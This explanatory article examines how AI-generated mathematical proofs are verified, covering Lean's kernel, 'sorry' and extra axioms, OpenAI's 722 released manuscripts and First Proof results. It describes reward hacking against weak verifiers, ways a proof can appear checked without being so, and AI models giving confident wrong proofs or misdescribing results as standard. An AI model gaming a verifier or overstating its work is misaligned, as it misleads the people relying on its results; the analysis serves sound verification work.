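# How AI-generated mathematics is checked, and how the checks fail

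## What it takes to check a mathematical claim

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must hold in every case it covers. Adding a few pairs of even numbers suggests that the sum of two even numbers is always even, but a proof rules out exceptions among the pairs nobody tried. Mathematicians build new results on old ones, so an error in one proof can undermine later results that depend on it. For most of the subject's history, mathematicians have guarded against such errors by reading each other's proofs. AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on a single day. How much to trust such a result depends on what checked it.

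Here, a verifier is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects a claimed result. An oracle is an idealised verifier that is always right. No real verifier is an oracle, so it matters how far each one falls short.

### Written proofs and their readers

A written proof is prose and formulas addressed to a specialist, and it has to leave out many steps. *Accepted proofs* (2023) points out that mathematicians would not get far if they went back to the axioms (the starting assumptions they accept without proof) every time. The reader fills in the missing steps, and only a reader who knows the field can tell a harmless omission from a gap in the argument.

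Journals therefore send a submission to one or more anonymous experts, who search it closely for fallacies. Editors usually choose referees who know the topic, often people the submission cites. The essay's author, who edits several journals, looks for "keen, generous champions of their field" with high standards, and concedes that referees' outlooks affect what they find acceptable. Choosing referees this way makes sense for improving a colleague's paper, but it is less clearly suited to catching a wrong argument that looks right.

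Some errors get through review. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) collects significant mistakes by highly regarded mathematicians, including some from Brent's own published papers. Sometimes referees cannot reach a verdict. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. No researcher can personally verify everything a new paper depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck". A new manuscript from an AI system usually has neither a known author nor a trusted journal behind it.

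Hales responded by having a computer check the proof. A computer needs a formal proof, which justifies every step by earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to axioms and basic rules, in a language that leaves no gaps for the reader to fill. Translating ordinary mathematical writing into such a language is called formalisation. For the Kepler conjecture, it took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. Formalisation has since become much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read that many lines, so people have to rely on the program that checks them.

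### Three properties of a verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, set out three properties a verifier should have. It should be sound, meaning that it accepts nothing false (their own wording, that its acceptances should track the truth, is a little looser). Checking a result should take far less work than producing one. The verifier should also be robust under optimisation, meaning that a system that searches for whatever the verifier will accept should not be able to get false claims through.

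If a verifier never accepts a false claim, no amount of searching will find one that it accepts, so soundness in this absolute sense makes robustness redundant. But people rarely establish absolute soundness. Instead, they count the verifier's mistakes on a sample of ordinary correct and incorrect proofs.

Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one incorrect proof in a thousand. A journal that handles fifty papers a year would hardly notice. But if an AI system writes 5,000 incorrect proofs of the same statement and submits them one at a time until one passes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, assuming the verifier's mistakes are independent. The reader then sees only the proof that passed. The problem is worse when the verifier takes little compute to run, because a system can more easily consult it 5,000 times. A system that learns from each verdict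 would need fewer tries.

There is a tidy mathematical version of this, for a system that produces N candidates and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P the verifier's score, both with a standard normal distribution, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is noise independent of P. Choosing the candidate with the highest P reveals nothing about its Z, which still averages zero. So the expected true quality of the winner is ρ times the expected value of the highest score. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 delivers half the benefit of a perfect one, at every N.

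In this case, more searching is half wasted, but it never makes the outcome worse. It can make the outcome worse when the verifier's errors have a pattern that the search can find, as Reddy M and Karmakar showed with a small example. The task was to recover a hidden program of four instructions, drawn from a set of six, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight test cases that it got right. One verifier ran the candidate. The other was a simple statistical model that used only the program's length, the instructions it contained, and which pairs of instructions were adjacent. With a single random candidate there was nothing to select, so the average true score was 0.079 with either verifier. With 2,048 candidates to choose from, the verifier that ran the programs made picks with an average true score of 0.831. The average for the statistical model's picks peaked at around 512 candidates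 and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the scores the model assigned kept rising.

In a larger version, with about ten billion possible programs, the weak verifier's performance levelled off instead of collapsing, and a stronger verifier kept improving. The researchers also had two Anthropic models judge real code without running it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's results fell from 84% to 73% of what perfect selection would have achieved. The stronger judge's results also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain. This is a preprint about short programs, so the direction of these results deserves more weight than the numbers.

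Reward hacking means scoring well with a verifier without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. It can happen without any intent to deceive. When Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 honest attempts at each problem and picked the one that the weaker judge most overrated, that judge's score exceeded the true score by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One small theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and most Lean proofs now build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems. The theorem below adapts an example from *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial.

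```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if n = 2k for some k. The next lines name the theorem, introduce two numbers m and n, and assume (under the labels `hm` and `hn`) that both are even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes after the second-to-last colon. The proof belongs after `by`, but it hasn't been written yet, and the word `sorry` is a placeholder for it. Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement, true or false, but prints a warning. Mathematicians often use it legitimately to sketch a long proof and fill in the parts later.

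Here is what replaces it:

```lean
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Since m and n are even, there are numbers j and k with m = 2j and n = 2k. Then j + k is the number that makes m + n even, because 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Lean turns these lines into a proof object and passes it to the kernel, the small core program that checks each step against fixed logical rules. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains the correspondence between logic and programming on which this design rests. A statement is a type, meaning a kind of data, and a proof is an item of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the item has the right type. Commands such as `rw` are programs too and may have bugs, but the kernel still checks the proof objects they produce.

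The kernel checks only that a theorem follows from the axioms it is given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but a user can declare more. The tutorial declares a contradiction as an axiom and derives 1 = 0 in one line. The kernel correctly accepts this, since 1 = 0 does follow from that axiom. `sorry` works the same way, through an axiom named `sorryAx` that proves anything. Typing `#print axioms` and a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, and any axiom beyond the standard three is a reason for concern. The command is useful because the tick marks in Lean's editor, as the Lean reference manual warns, appear beside a finished theorem even when it depends on an earlier one whose proof is still `sorry`.

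### From a question to a published paper

First, a question is translated from words into a formal statement. Then a person or system finds a formal proof of that statement, the kernel accepts or rejects the proof, and a paper reports the result. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are done correctly.

The first thing to check is whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the text it translates. The kernel can't check this because it has no access to the text. Suppose the definition of `IsEven` in the example above had 1 in place of 2. Every number is 1 times itself, so every number would count as "even". The same three lines of proof would still work, the kernel would accept them, and the axioms would be in order. The theorem would still be called `even_add_even`, but it would no longer be about even numbers.

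Real cases are harder to spot. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim a Lean proof, warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something that is not the Riemann Hypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers and then prove a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the Lean statements of some famous problems. For anything else, a Lean expert has to compare the statement with the claim.

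A statement in Lean can appear to be proved when it isn't, because the proof contains `sorry` or relies on an extra axiom, or because someone mistakes the statement itself for a proof. For example, anyone can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean without proving it.

The kernel's verdict can also be unreliable. Lean may not have compiled the file containing the main theorem, or the software around the kernel may fail to report an error. Morrison (2025) traced some mistaken claims that the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved theorems to an interface bug in an old version of Lean. Rarely, the kernel itself has a bug. How many of these problems to guard against depends on where the proof came from. The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the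 malicious category, for which it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment, rechecks it with Lean's kernel, a separately written external checker such as nanoda, or both, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement using only permitted axioms.

This is about as strong as checking currently gets, but it still requires trusting Lean's logic, the comparator tool and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the trusted statement, and assuming that the checkers used don't all share a bug. Rute (2025) complained on the Lean community's forum that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for adversarial situations, in which he included AI proofs.

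The last thing to check is the paper itself. The kernel has checked a formal statement and a formal proof, which the paper either omits or puts in an appendix. The paper's written argument may follow a different route from the formal proof and have a gap of its own. The kernel also doesn't check the paper's claims of importance. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers and an adviser to the organisation that develops Lean, points out that Lean will certify a statement as trivial as 17 + 18 = 35.

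### Ranking the verifiers

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the signals that can support a scientific claim, with formal verifiers first, executable tests second, and human judgement and model opinion together in the lowest band. This order is workable for mathematics.

The kernel of a proof assistant is the hardest check to exploit, because it is small and its rules are fixed. The work is in formalising the claim and its proof before the kernel can check them.

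A numerical evaluator is a program that takes a candidate object, such as an arrangement of points, and computes whether or how well it meets the stated conditions. It is fast and needs no formal proof. But it enforces only the conditions somebody coded, with whatever rounding the code allows, so a search will find objects that score well by violating any condition the programmer forgot.

A human referee is slow, expensive and fallible, as the Kepler episode showed, but a referee can notice that a theorem does not answer the question. The slowness also gives some protection, because nobody can have a referee check 5,000 drafts overnight in the hope that a flawed one is accepted.

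The language-model judge, a model asked or trained to decide whether a written proof is correct, ranks last. People use it because it is the only one of the four that is both inexpensive and able to read ordinary mathematical prose. But a system can query it endlessly, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof. A strong model may well check a routine calculation better than a tired referee, so the order of the bottom two is debatable, though less so under heavy optimisation.

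Checking can fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. In the first, no reliable verifier exists for the result. The proof is in prose, nobody has formalised it, the few people who could judge it have not read it, and the approval of other AI agents is used in place of a check. Adding more agents does little if they share a blind spot, so the result needs a formalisation or a competent reader. In the second, a verifier accepts something false, or certifies a different claim from the one people think it checked. This failure is harder to notice because the result appears to have been verified. Further searching against the same verifier only makes another false acceptance more likely, so someone has to examine the verifier and the exact statement it accepted.

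## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, released before full checking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing website. One of its unreleased AI models had produced them, and no journal had refereed any of them. Some came with a Lean proof that anyone can run, but more than half of the main results had only a written argument. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts.

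### What the release contained

OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. So 372 is a better starting figure than 722 for the number of separate discoveries.

The results came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.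 OpenAI departed from this procedure for a few results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, where people edited the write-up for readability.

Many of the manuscripts concern famous problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 families, chosen for the prominence of their problems. One family contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another contains a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Xie had an AI model read each family and did not run any of the Lean proofs, so the survey is a guide to what the manuscripts contain but provides little evidence about whether they are right.

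### What the 42% and 50% figures count

OpenAI said that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones could have problems. News reports give two figures for how much had been checked.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site that takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, cites Retraction Watch as quoting a company representative who said OpenAI published about 50% of the results without full verification. That is well below the 58% of main results that lack a Lean proof. The representative may have been rounding, counting all results instead of main ones, or treating some results as fully verified without Lean. The 42% is the more useful number because it counts main results that have a Lean proof, while Fakti.bg does not define "full verification".

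Neither figure measures how many results an independent mathematician has approved. Xie notes that OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status of the Lean proofs as "unchecked".

A Lean proof in a family also does not always cover the headline result. On a first reading, Xie labelled the headline result as formalised in 19 of the 38 families, though Xie had inspected only part of the claim in two of these. In five other families, the label covered only a companion result or supporting lemmas. For example, one family concerns the largest possible number of "mutually unbiased bases" in six dimensions, a question from quantum theory. The manuscript puts the number at three, while the Lean companion shows only that it is at most five. Someone who saw Lean files in that family's folder could easily think that a computer had checked the answer. Xie also found Lean proofs for four families that were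 missing from OpenAI's catalogue, so a count based on the catalogue could be too low.

Formal verification varies a lot by field. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports full Lean proofs for 99 of 121 problems in theoretical computer science. Coverage looks much lower in number theory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialty. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. The overall figure of 42% is therefore probably too high for number theory.

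OpenAI sensibly set up the Lean proofs for comparator. But the settings that Xie inspected turn off the optional recheck with nanoda, an external checker, so only Lean's own kernel checks the proofs. Anyone with enough computing power can turn the recheck back on.

### One wrong sign and three withdrawals

OpenAI announced the withdrawals on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others depended on.

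A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. Many are harmless, but some invalidate the proof. Suppose a proof needs two terms to cancel, so that a − a = 0. If the second term should have had a plus sign, the sum is 2a, and the steps that relied on its being zero no longer follow.

The two dependent manuscripts relied on a construction, a mathematical object built to have certain properties. Each of their own steps could have been correct, but correcting the sign left no proof that such an object existed, so their theorems were unproved. The theorems may still be true, and someone may find another proof. A referee who checked every line of a dependent manuscript but took the construction on trust could have approved it.

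Human mathematicians run the same risk. But some time usually passes between a result and the work that depends on it, which gives other people a chance to find mistakes. OpenAI released the original argument and its consequences on the same day.

Some chains in the release are longer. One manuscript claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Xie, the proof depends on another of the new manuscripts, about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture in number theory, and that manuscript depends in turn on an unrefereed preprint from August 2026. Neither OpenAI manuscript has a Lean proof. If each of the three documents had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be 0.9³, or about 73%. The Hilbert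 manuscript also uses a further OpenAI result, which lowers the figure again. In most of the families that Xie surveyed, the main result doesn't depend on other OpenAI manuscripts.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Infobae's summary, Scientific American reported that OpenAI withdrew the papers after experts detected a significant error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that researchers found errors in some of the papers and that OpenAI identified the sign error. Both accounts could be true if, for example, an outside reader raised a doubt and OpenAI's staff then traced the error. If the audit found the error unaided, OpenAI had a working check but ran it a day too late. If outsiders found it, the correction depended on someone happening to pick that manuscript out of 722.

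### Fourteen revisions and some new Lean proofs

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time. According to its description, quoted by Retraction Watch, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an update to one outdated citation. A repaired proof leaves the theorem unchanged, but a corrected statement means that the original theorem was wrong or badly put. According to Infobae, The Conversation described some of the corrected papers as having had flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

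OpenAI has said it will publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, also promised to add new formalisations. The version of the repository that Xie used for a later review listed 719 manuscripts in the same 372 families, so the net loss was only the three withdrawn manuscripts. That version also linked to a Lean proof of the main claim in a family on a conjecture of Erdős. In the first reading, Xie had recorded only a companion result for that family. Xie did not run the linked proof either.

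Chen and colleagues also completed some of the missing Lean proofs using their system, Turing Agent, in which one type of AI agent translates a theorem into Lean and another writes the proof. The proof-writing agents split a theorem into smaller claims, and the system accepts the split only when Lean confirms that the smaller claims together imply the theorem. Agents then prove the smaller claims, in parallel where possible, and further split any they fail to prove. Finally, a separate Lean kernel checks the whole proof, and a language model compares the proof with the original argument.

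The researchers describe three results from the 22 computer-science problems that had lacked full Lean proofs. The hardest concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle about variables that can be true or false. Each clause in the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and requires at least one of them to hold. If you keep adding random clauses, at some point no assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Let Hₙ be the number of clauses at that point, in a puzzle with n variables. The theorem is that the variance of Hₙ, a measure of how much it fluctuates, satisfies

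Var(Hₙ) ≤ Cn

for some constant C. OpenAI's Lean files had proved only a weaker bound, proportional to n log n. Turing Agent proved the stronger one, with 108 auxiliary claims along the way. The second result is about how sharply the properties of random networks change as connections become more likely. OpenAI's files had most of the framework but left one lemma unfinished, and Turing Agent completed the proof with 27 auxiliary claims.

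The third task comes from OpenAI's problem "Uniform matrix hitting points in every positive characteristic". Positive characteristic refers to number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Turing Agent instead proved a companion result for characteristic zero, which covers systems such as the ordinary fractions. OpenAI's Lean library already contained the main mathematical step, so Turing Agent mostly had to connect two ways of writing the same formulas. Chen and colleagues say plainly in the body of their paper that they targeted the companion result, but their abstract counts it among three previously unresolved tasks that they completed. Someone who read only the abstract might think that a computer had now checked the theorem in the title.

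In their benchmark tests on 143 theorems from computer-science papers, Lean accepted between 97% and 99% of Turing Agent's translations, depending on the model that powered it. Only 57% to 62% also passed a review of whether they meant the same as the original. Another language model did that review, so the review percentages are approximate, but the gap is large.

### Whether to publish before checking

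Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs before the others, because many mathematicians are sceptical of AI. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs not verified in Lean. Buzzard warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results.

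OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics. It also had reason to release them quickly, because in September it had claimed that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without saying which ones, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't assess claims without proofs. An independent advisory group of mathematicians then urged AI companies to publish results promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group later advised OpenAI on the release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that it did not vouch for the results.

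There is something to be said for releasing rough work. Xie points out that a lemma can be valid and useful even if the proof around it fails, and says that a lemma from one of the manuscripts has already led to a further theorem about circuits. (That family was one of those labelled as having a Lean proof, so it would have been in Townsend's first batch anyway.)

But OpenAI could have published early without announcing everything at once. It knew which results had Lean proofs, so it could have announced those and posted the others separately, clearly labeled as unchecked. Formalizing the whole faulty argument in Lean would have exposed the wrong sign. Townsend's proposal would have made OpenAI's headline number less impressive but had few other drawbacks.

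The burden of releasing the manuscripts this way falls mostly on readers. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the abstracts was overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

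Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help people judge the successes. Suppose that the model correctly solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for just 1% of the other 3,650. If OpenAI published all of these proofs, about 37 would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. The real share could be much higher or lower, depending on how often the model reports success when it has failed. Readers can't work that out from the published manuscripts alone.

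### Why the withdrawals don't give an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, have been withdrawn. Most of the manuscripts have probably not been read closely, so the low rate doesn't show that the rest are correct. Some are at least 170 pages long. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of the colleague's own favourite problems, and mathematicians expect that understanding all the material could take months or years.

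The number of withdrawals depends on how many manuscripts are wrong, what share of them people have read closely, and how often a close reader catches the flaw. Suppose that readers catch 80% of flaws. If 10% of the manuscripts are wrong and people have closely read 5% of them, the expected number of withdrawals is

722 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9.

If only 0.5% are wrong and people have closely read all of them, it is

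722 × 0.005 × 1 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9.

So three withdrawals are what you would expect in either case, even though the error rate is twenty times higher in the first.

The withdrawal count is also a weak guide to the error rate because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they are closer to one observation than three. OpenAI says it will withdraw manuscripts it cannot fix, so fixable errors appear as revisions instead. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts gives 17, or about 2.4%, but that total includes minor changes and omits errors nobody has noticed. To measure the error rate, specialists would have to thoroughly check a random sample of manuscripts and report how many failed, ideally with separate figures for results with and without Lean proofs.

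### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October, OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems and released the model's output for two of them. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether this theory "exists", meaning that it has a firm mathematical foundation, and whether it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but has kept the 1,147-page proof private.

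Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a "shepherding committee" of five physicists is deciding what to do with the Yang–Mills proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. OpenAI did the reverse three weeks earlier. Holding the proof back should keep other people from building on a faulty argument, but it leaves five readers to do work that would otherwise be open to every specialist in the field. The Kepler proof had fewer pages, and its referees still couldn't certify all of it. As of early November 2026, the committee had not released the Yang–Mills proof, and nobody outside the process could check it.

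## First Proof and the difficulty of grading research-level answers

The five readers on the Yang–Mills committee have no known solution to compare the proof with. Small groups of experts also judged AI proofs in First Proof, a project mathematicians launched in February 2026, but their job was easier because the people who set the problems had already solved them.

### Ten questions with the answers held back

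In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own research, mostly as lemmas in larger projects. The person who set each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The group published the questions on 5 February with the answers encrypted, and released the answers on 13 February. Until then, an AI system could not find the intended proofs online or recall them from its training data.

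The problems weren't perfectly isolated from public material. Martin Hairer had once put a brief sketch of his proof for Problem 1 on his homepage, and in the organisers' own trials ChatGPT cited the sketch as though it were a detailed proof. For Problem 10, a model found a faster method than Tamara Kolda's, and she then traced the main idea to an existing paper. According to Scientific American, public models gave confident proofs for all ten problems in these trials, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

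A question can have many valid proofs, so an expert has to read each answer. First Proof's organisers did not grade submissions, so entrants had to assess their own answers with whatever experts they could recruit. The organisers called the exercise an experiment rather than a benchmark.

### Aletheia's answers and abstentions

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's entry. Aletheia is a research agent powered by the company's Gemini models, and an earlier version had worked through 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős. Its Generator writes a proof, which its Verifier must approve. The team pasted in the ten questions unchanged and ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different Gemini base models.

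Gemini 3 Deep Think then checked each proof further, using a prompt that the team had written in advance. The prompt tells the model to act as a reviewer for a top journal, analyse the problem independently, and go through the proof line by line. The model must then choose one of three verdicts: correct, wrong or fixable. "Fixable" means the core approach is sound but the write-up needs repairs, which the model makes itself. No human intervened until the final proofs were ready for experts to read.

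Both versions abstained on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Sometimes the agent reported that it had found no solution, and sometimes it ran out of time. Version B wrote an answer to Problem 3, but the final check marked it wrong. That left twelve proofs, two for each of the other six problems. The table gives the experts' verdicts on them, next to OpenAI's opinion of its own answers.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | OpenAI's view of its own answer |
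|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no answer | no answer | none given |
| 2 | correct | correct | likely correct, then incorrect |
| 3 | no answer | no answer | none given |
| 4 | no answer | no answer | high chance of being correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question | high chance of being correct |
| 6 | no answer | no answer | high chance of being correct |
| 7 | critically flawed | correct | none given |
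| 8 | inadequate | correct, by 5 votes to 2 | none given |
| 9 | correct | correct | high chance of being correct |
| 10 | correct | correct | high chance of being correct |

Google DeepMind counts six problems as solved, taking the better of two answers to each. The team chose a preferred answer for each problem and acknowledges that it drew on its own expertise to do so. Choosing between the two answers at random would have given 4.5 accepted answers on average. Experts accepted nine of the twelve proofs that passed the automated check, so a reader who knew only that a proof had passed should have been about 75% confident in it. Twelve proofs is a small sample, and some of the experts had ties to Google.

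The abstentions helped. If the agents had had to answer every problem and all eight extra answers had been wrong, the share of good answers would have fallen from 75% to 45%. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving power for greater accuracy, because expert time is scarce. But an abstention is weak evidence about the problem itself, since OpenAI thinks its model solved two of the four problems Aletheia left blank.

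Version B's answer to Problem 5 failed in a different way. It used an old meaning of "slice filtration", a technical term in the question. The experts classed this as a misinterpretation and didn't check the mathematics, so the proof could still be valid under the old meaning.

### The wrong step in proof 7A

Version A's answer to Problem 7 is the clearest case in First Proof of a wrong proof that passed several AI checks. The problem is about manifolds, which are shapes that look like ordinary flat space near every point. A manifold has a "universal cover", an unwrapped version of itself, in the way that an endless line is an unwrapped circle. The problem asks whether a certain kind of manifold can exist. If it did, its universal cover M would have two properties:

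- M has a symmetry σ that moves every point and returns every point to its starting place when applied twice.
- M is "rationally acyclic", meaning that one standard way of detecting holes cannot distinguish it from a single point.

Both arguments in proof 7A depend on a claim about the Euler characteristic, written χ. For a shape built from finitely many pieces, this is the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, and so on in higher dimensions. The symmetry σ matches the pieces in pairs. If you glue each point to its partner, each pair becomes one piece of a new shape, M/σ. Therefore

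χ(M) = 2 χ(M/σ),

and χ(M) must be even. But a single point has an Euler characteristic of 1, so a rationally acyclic M has one too. Since 1 is odd, the manifold can't exist.

However, M has infinitely many pieces. Mathematicians can still define χ for many infinite shapes by counting holes, but the formula came from counting pieces in pairs, and it can fail when there are infinitely many. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, gave an example in the official comments, an infinite space with a symmetry like σ. The space and its glued version both have an Euler characteristic of 1, so the formula would give 1 = 2.

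Aletheia's Verifier passed the proof. The final check then called it fixable and revised it, although the core approach was wrong. Both checks ran on Gemini models, so they weren't independent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had difficulty constructing a precise disproof, according to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a study of automated proof checking. Before testing their own checking agent on 7A, the researchers cut its second argument and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the extra argument and the missing assumption were likely to distract the agent from the real error.

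Problem 7 also used about ten times as much computation as anything the Aletheia team had seen before, partly because it took more rounds to produce a proof that the Verifier accepted. More rounds give the Verifier more chances to accept a wrong proof, but they may also have helped version B produce its proof of the same problem, which all three experts accepted.

### OpenAI's answer to Problem 2

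OpenAI ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten problems and published ten attempts on 14 February. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. Staff also asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented, and passed work between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

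Under First Proof's guidelines, the AI should not rely on people for mathematical ideas. The introduction to Kolda's guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, describes such input as strictly against the rules. OpenAI concedes that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation requires. Without full transcripts, it's hard to say how much the human suggestions mattered.

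OpenAI at first claimed six solutions, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported. By 20 February, it had decided that its answer to Problem 2 was wrong, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It thought the other five had a high chance of being correct.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the mistake. But Paul Nelson, who set Problem 2, described how ChatGPT 5.2 Pro went wrong on it in the organisers' trials. The problem asks for one function, W, that works for every member π of a large family. In some attempts, the model chose a different W for each π. That problem is much easier, and its solution was already well known.

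In the best attempt, ChatGPT found a suitable W and then needed to show that a certain integral, a kind of continuous sum, was not zero. It tried to choose another function, V, so that the quantity inside the integral was constant wherever it wasn't zero. Constant values can't cancel each other out, so this would have finished the proof. But Nelson showed that no such choice is possible in general. ChatGPT had justified the choice with a result about V that it called standard but that contradicts one of V's basic properties, so a reader who trusted that description would have missed the error.

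### Thirty referees for 39 answers

The organisers found some of the first-round answers nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They also struggled to tell how much of the work the AI had done. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they ran every system themselves, with no human help after the start and a 24-hour limit. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models and turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal ones.

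The organisers also recruited 30 specialist referees, three for each of ten new problems, and brought them together at Harvard for two days in June. They labelled each answer with an animal's name instead of the system's name, and two or three referees read it. The organisers took donations from Anthropic and OpenAI towards the costs, but did not use that money to pay the editors who made the final decisions.

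Producing the answers was cheap by comparison. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117, or about $12 each. The four systems together used about $9,100 of computing to produce 39 answers, which needed at least 78 expert reports. A good verifier should take far less work than the system it checks, but here the checking probably took more.

Referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two ratings counted as passes. When some referees asked where to draw the line between minor and major revisions, the organisers suggested calling a revision minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist's fix without checking it.

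Seventeen of the 39 answers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that consulted several models, gave six passing answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA system built on it gave five each. A Princeton system, which had technical trouble during the run, gave one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with six or seven. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and the organisers thought it might well have solved it.

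A pass meant that the mathematics was right or nearly right, not that a journal would accept the paper. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 passed even though it followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without citing it. The organisers say a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper immediately for that.

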